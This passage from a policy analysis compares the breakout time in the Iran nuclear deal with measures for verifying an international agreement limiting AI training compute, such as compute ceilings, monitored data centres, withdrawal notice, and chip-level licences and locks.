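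The deal's deadlines for a response fitted within that year. Inspectors might have to wait up to 24 days to enter a suspicious site, the dispute procedure could take 35 days, and snapback took 30. That total of 89 days left about nine months for sanctions to have an effect or for a government to prepare an attack. But the one-year estimate covered only the time needed to make the material for a bomb, and it assumed that Iran would make it at known plants.

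The extra time was also temporary. The limit on centrifuges was due to last ten years, and the limit on uranium 15 years. President Obama said in April 2015 that the breakout time could fall almost to zero towards the end of the 15 years, as Iran installed better centrifuges.

The breakout time fell sooner than that, after the United States left the deal and Iran began to exceed the limits. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior US defence official, told Congress that it had fallen from about 12 months to about 12 days. The European governments initially had a year to respond, but let it run out before using snapback.

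### What a year would cost in AI

An AI agreement could limit chips as the Iran deal limited centrifuges. Aarne and Petrie say that tracking the supply chain would be enough to enforce a cap on each country's total. But for a training run of 10^26 FLOP to take a year, a country could have only about 7,900 chips like Nvidia's H100, and the world has around 20 million AI chips. The United States and China would have to give up nearly all of theirs, whereas Iran kept about a third of its installed centrifuges. If training methods kept improving at the recent rate, the cap would have to fall to about 2,600 chips after a year.

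Trained AI models, the counterpart to the uranium stockpile, are even harder to remove. Iran shipped most of its low-enriched uranium to Russia, but nobody can collect every copy of a model whose weights are public. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP each, over ten times the limit in MIRI's draft, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Anyone who has the weights of such a model can develop it further.

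MIRI's draft therefore lets countries keep their chips and combines several weaker measures. In the most detailed survey of the technology, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that inspectors could visit data centres immediately, but that most other methods would need years of research. The readiness column relies mainly on their survey, so it could miss recent progress.

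| Measure | What it changes in the inequality | Ready in 2026? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute ceiling | More of the breakout counts as a breach, so the response can start earlier | The rule is, but checking it remains difficult | Less capable AI and restricted research |
| Chips in monitored sites | Shorter detection lag and time to a finding | Inspections and cameras are, but remote checks need more secure chips | Exposure of commercial and military secrets |
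| Monitoring during training | Detection lag close to zero | On-site staff are, but most automated checks are not | Access to code and data |
| 12 months' notice of withdrawal | An open breakout starts a year later | Needs no technology | Members cannot leave quickly |
| Limits built into chips | Longer breakout, or a faster decision and effect | Not for rivals that distrust each other | More expensive chips and power over other countries |

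A lower compute limit would leave more time to respond to a violation. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips would take 29 days. It would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP after seven hours, leaving nearly all of the 29 days for a response. If the limit were 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the first half of the run would be legal, leaving about two weeks.

This advantage shrinks as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third of its previous level each year, then in just over four years a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP could match one of today's 10^26 FLOP runs. The head of the draft's technical body can therefore change the limits in an emergency for up to 30 days, after which the Executive Council has to approve the change.

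The draft also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think the agreement would fail otherwise. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. A handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

The draft's rule on declared sites applies to any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. This would help them notice a breach, but it would not slow a government that expelled them and kept the chips, as North Korea did with its plutonium.

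Slower connections between chips might give an agreement more time. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could still run models that answer users' questions, but could not be used efficiently in a large training run. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology.

A violator with 100,000 chips would have to reconnect almost 800 groups before it could begin, and inspectors could see this work happening. Nobody has published a measurement of how long the reconnection would take. Training methods that work over slow connections would make the limit less useful.

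**Monitoring during training.** For runs that need approval, MIRI's draft gives the technical body access to the code and data. The body can examine the model at set points and pause the run if it finds something alarming. Permanent supervision has precedents, such as the two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant in the United States. A pause is the fastest response in the draft because it takes effect at once. But it works only at a declared site where the government still obeys the inspectors.

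Inspectors also need to check that the operator has described its work truthfully. One method is to repeat parts of the computation in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Repeating the computation would expose code and data that companies and armies want to keep secret.

The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and MIRI's draft requires 12. During that year, the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. The state can still face Protective Actions after it leaves.

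The longer notice would help significantly if the state kept to it. If the Council took 28 days to order sanctions and the sanctions took another 60 to have an effect, even three months would be just enough. If the Council took 322 days, as in Iran's first case, the total would be 382 days, missing a 12-month deadline by 17 days.

Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, to match the fastest construction time for a data centre. With a 12-month notice period, members would still be bound by the limits while a country outside the agreement built a data centre and caught up. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, about 28 per cent had a notice period of four months or less.

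A state that wants to cheat can ignore the notice period. North Korea declared in January 2003 that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day, saying it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. A government that wants to leave in order to build more powerful AI also has little reason to hand over its chips first. How well the clause works therefore depends on the threatened consequences for breaking it.

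### Limits built into the chips

A government would find it harder to remove a device from every AI chip than to expel an inspector. Aarne and Petrie describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip, check what the chip was computing and, in some versions, block forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Making it secure enough for rival governments to trust is a bigger task, and those governments might insist on designing it together.

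Aarne and Petrie suggest, as an illustration, that security might add 5 per cent to the price of a chip, or 10 per cent if two rival blocs each supplied their own components. At 2025 H100 prices, that would add roughly $160 million to $310 million to the cost of 100,000 chips.

One version would require each chip to have a digital operating licence that other countries had to renew. If the licences lasted a week, a finding on day 10 in the existing data centre would lead to the chips stopping by day 17, with 12 days of training left. That would be fast enough, and it wouldn't need a Council vote or an air strike. The violator could still have copied the unfinished model, but it would need unlocked chips to continue training it.

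This is also one of the few measures that could work against the United States or China, because neither could veto the expiry of a licence. Scher and colleagues mention a harsher version, in which each country could permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, but leave it out of their draft.

The power to shut down chips through such a licence is also dangerous, because a country could use it to win a trade dispute, and a false alarm could shut down hospitals and businesses that rely on AI. Requiring several governments to agree before a chip loses its licence would reduce that risk, but it would bring back the problem of the veto. Aarne and Petrie suggest always allowing small amounts of computing and approved uses, so that a shutdown would not stop everything.

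Another version would enforce the treaty's limits with a lock built into the chips, which would block any forbidden run. No government could change the rules alone. To break out, a government would have to defeat the lock or make new chips, which could take much longer than 29 days. But if one country secretly got around the lock, the others would still be bound by it. They might need a long time to unlock their own chips, and the cheater could use that time to build a lead.

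Aarne and Petrie therefore think that chips which only report what they are doing would probably make an agreement more stable. If one side cheated, the other could resume its own work at once. A simplified version of their model shows why the size of the lead matters. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a country and winning an AI race is worth 1.5, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If cheating first gives the country a 75 per cent chance of winning, it is worth

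*0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − risk of catastrophe)*

Cheating is then not worth it if the country thinks a race carries more than an 11 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the head start raised the country's chance of winning to 90 per cent, the risk would have to exceed 26 per cent. These values are illustrative, but they suggest that a lock could weaken an agreement if it stopped the honest side from responding.

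A compromise would be to lock the chips but let both sides lift the limits once one of them defected. The two sides would have to agree in advance on who decides that a defection has happened, and a mistaken decision would start a race between them. Even after a real defection, lifting the limits would not stop the violator. It would only give the other country a chance to keep up, and it would restart the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Iklé doubted in 1961 that restoring the old balance would deter anyone.
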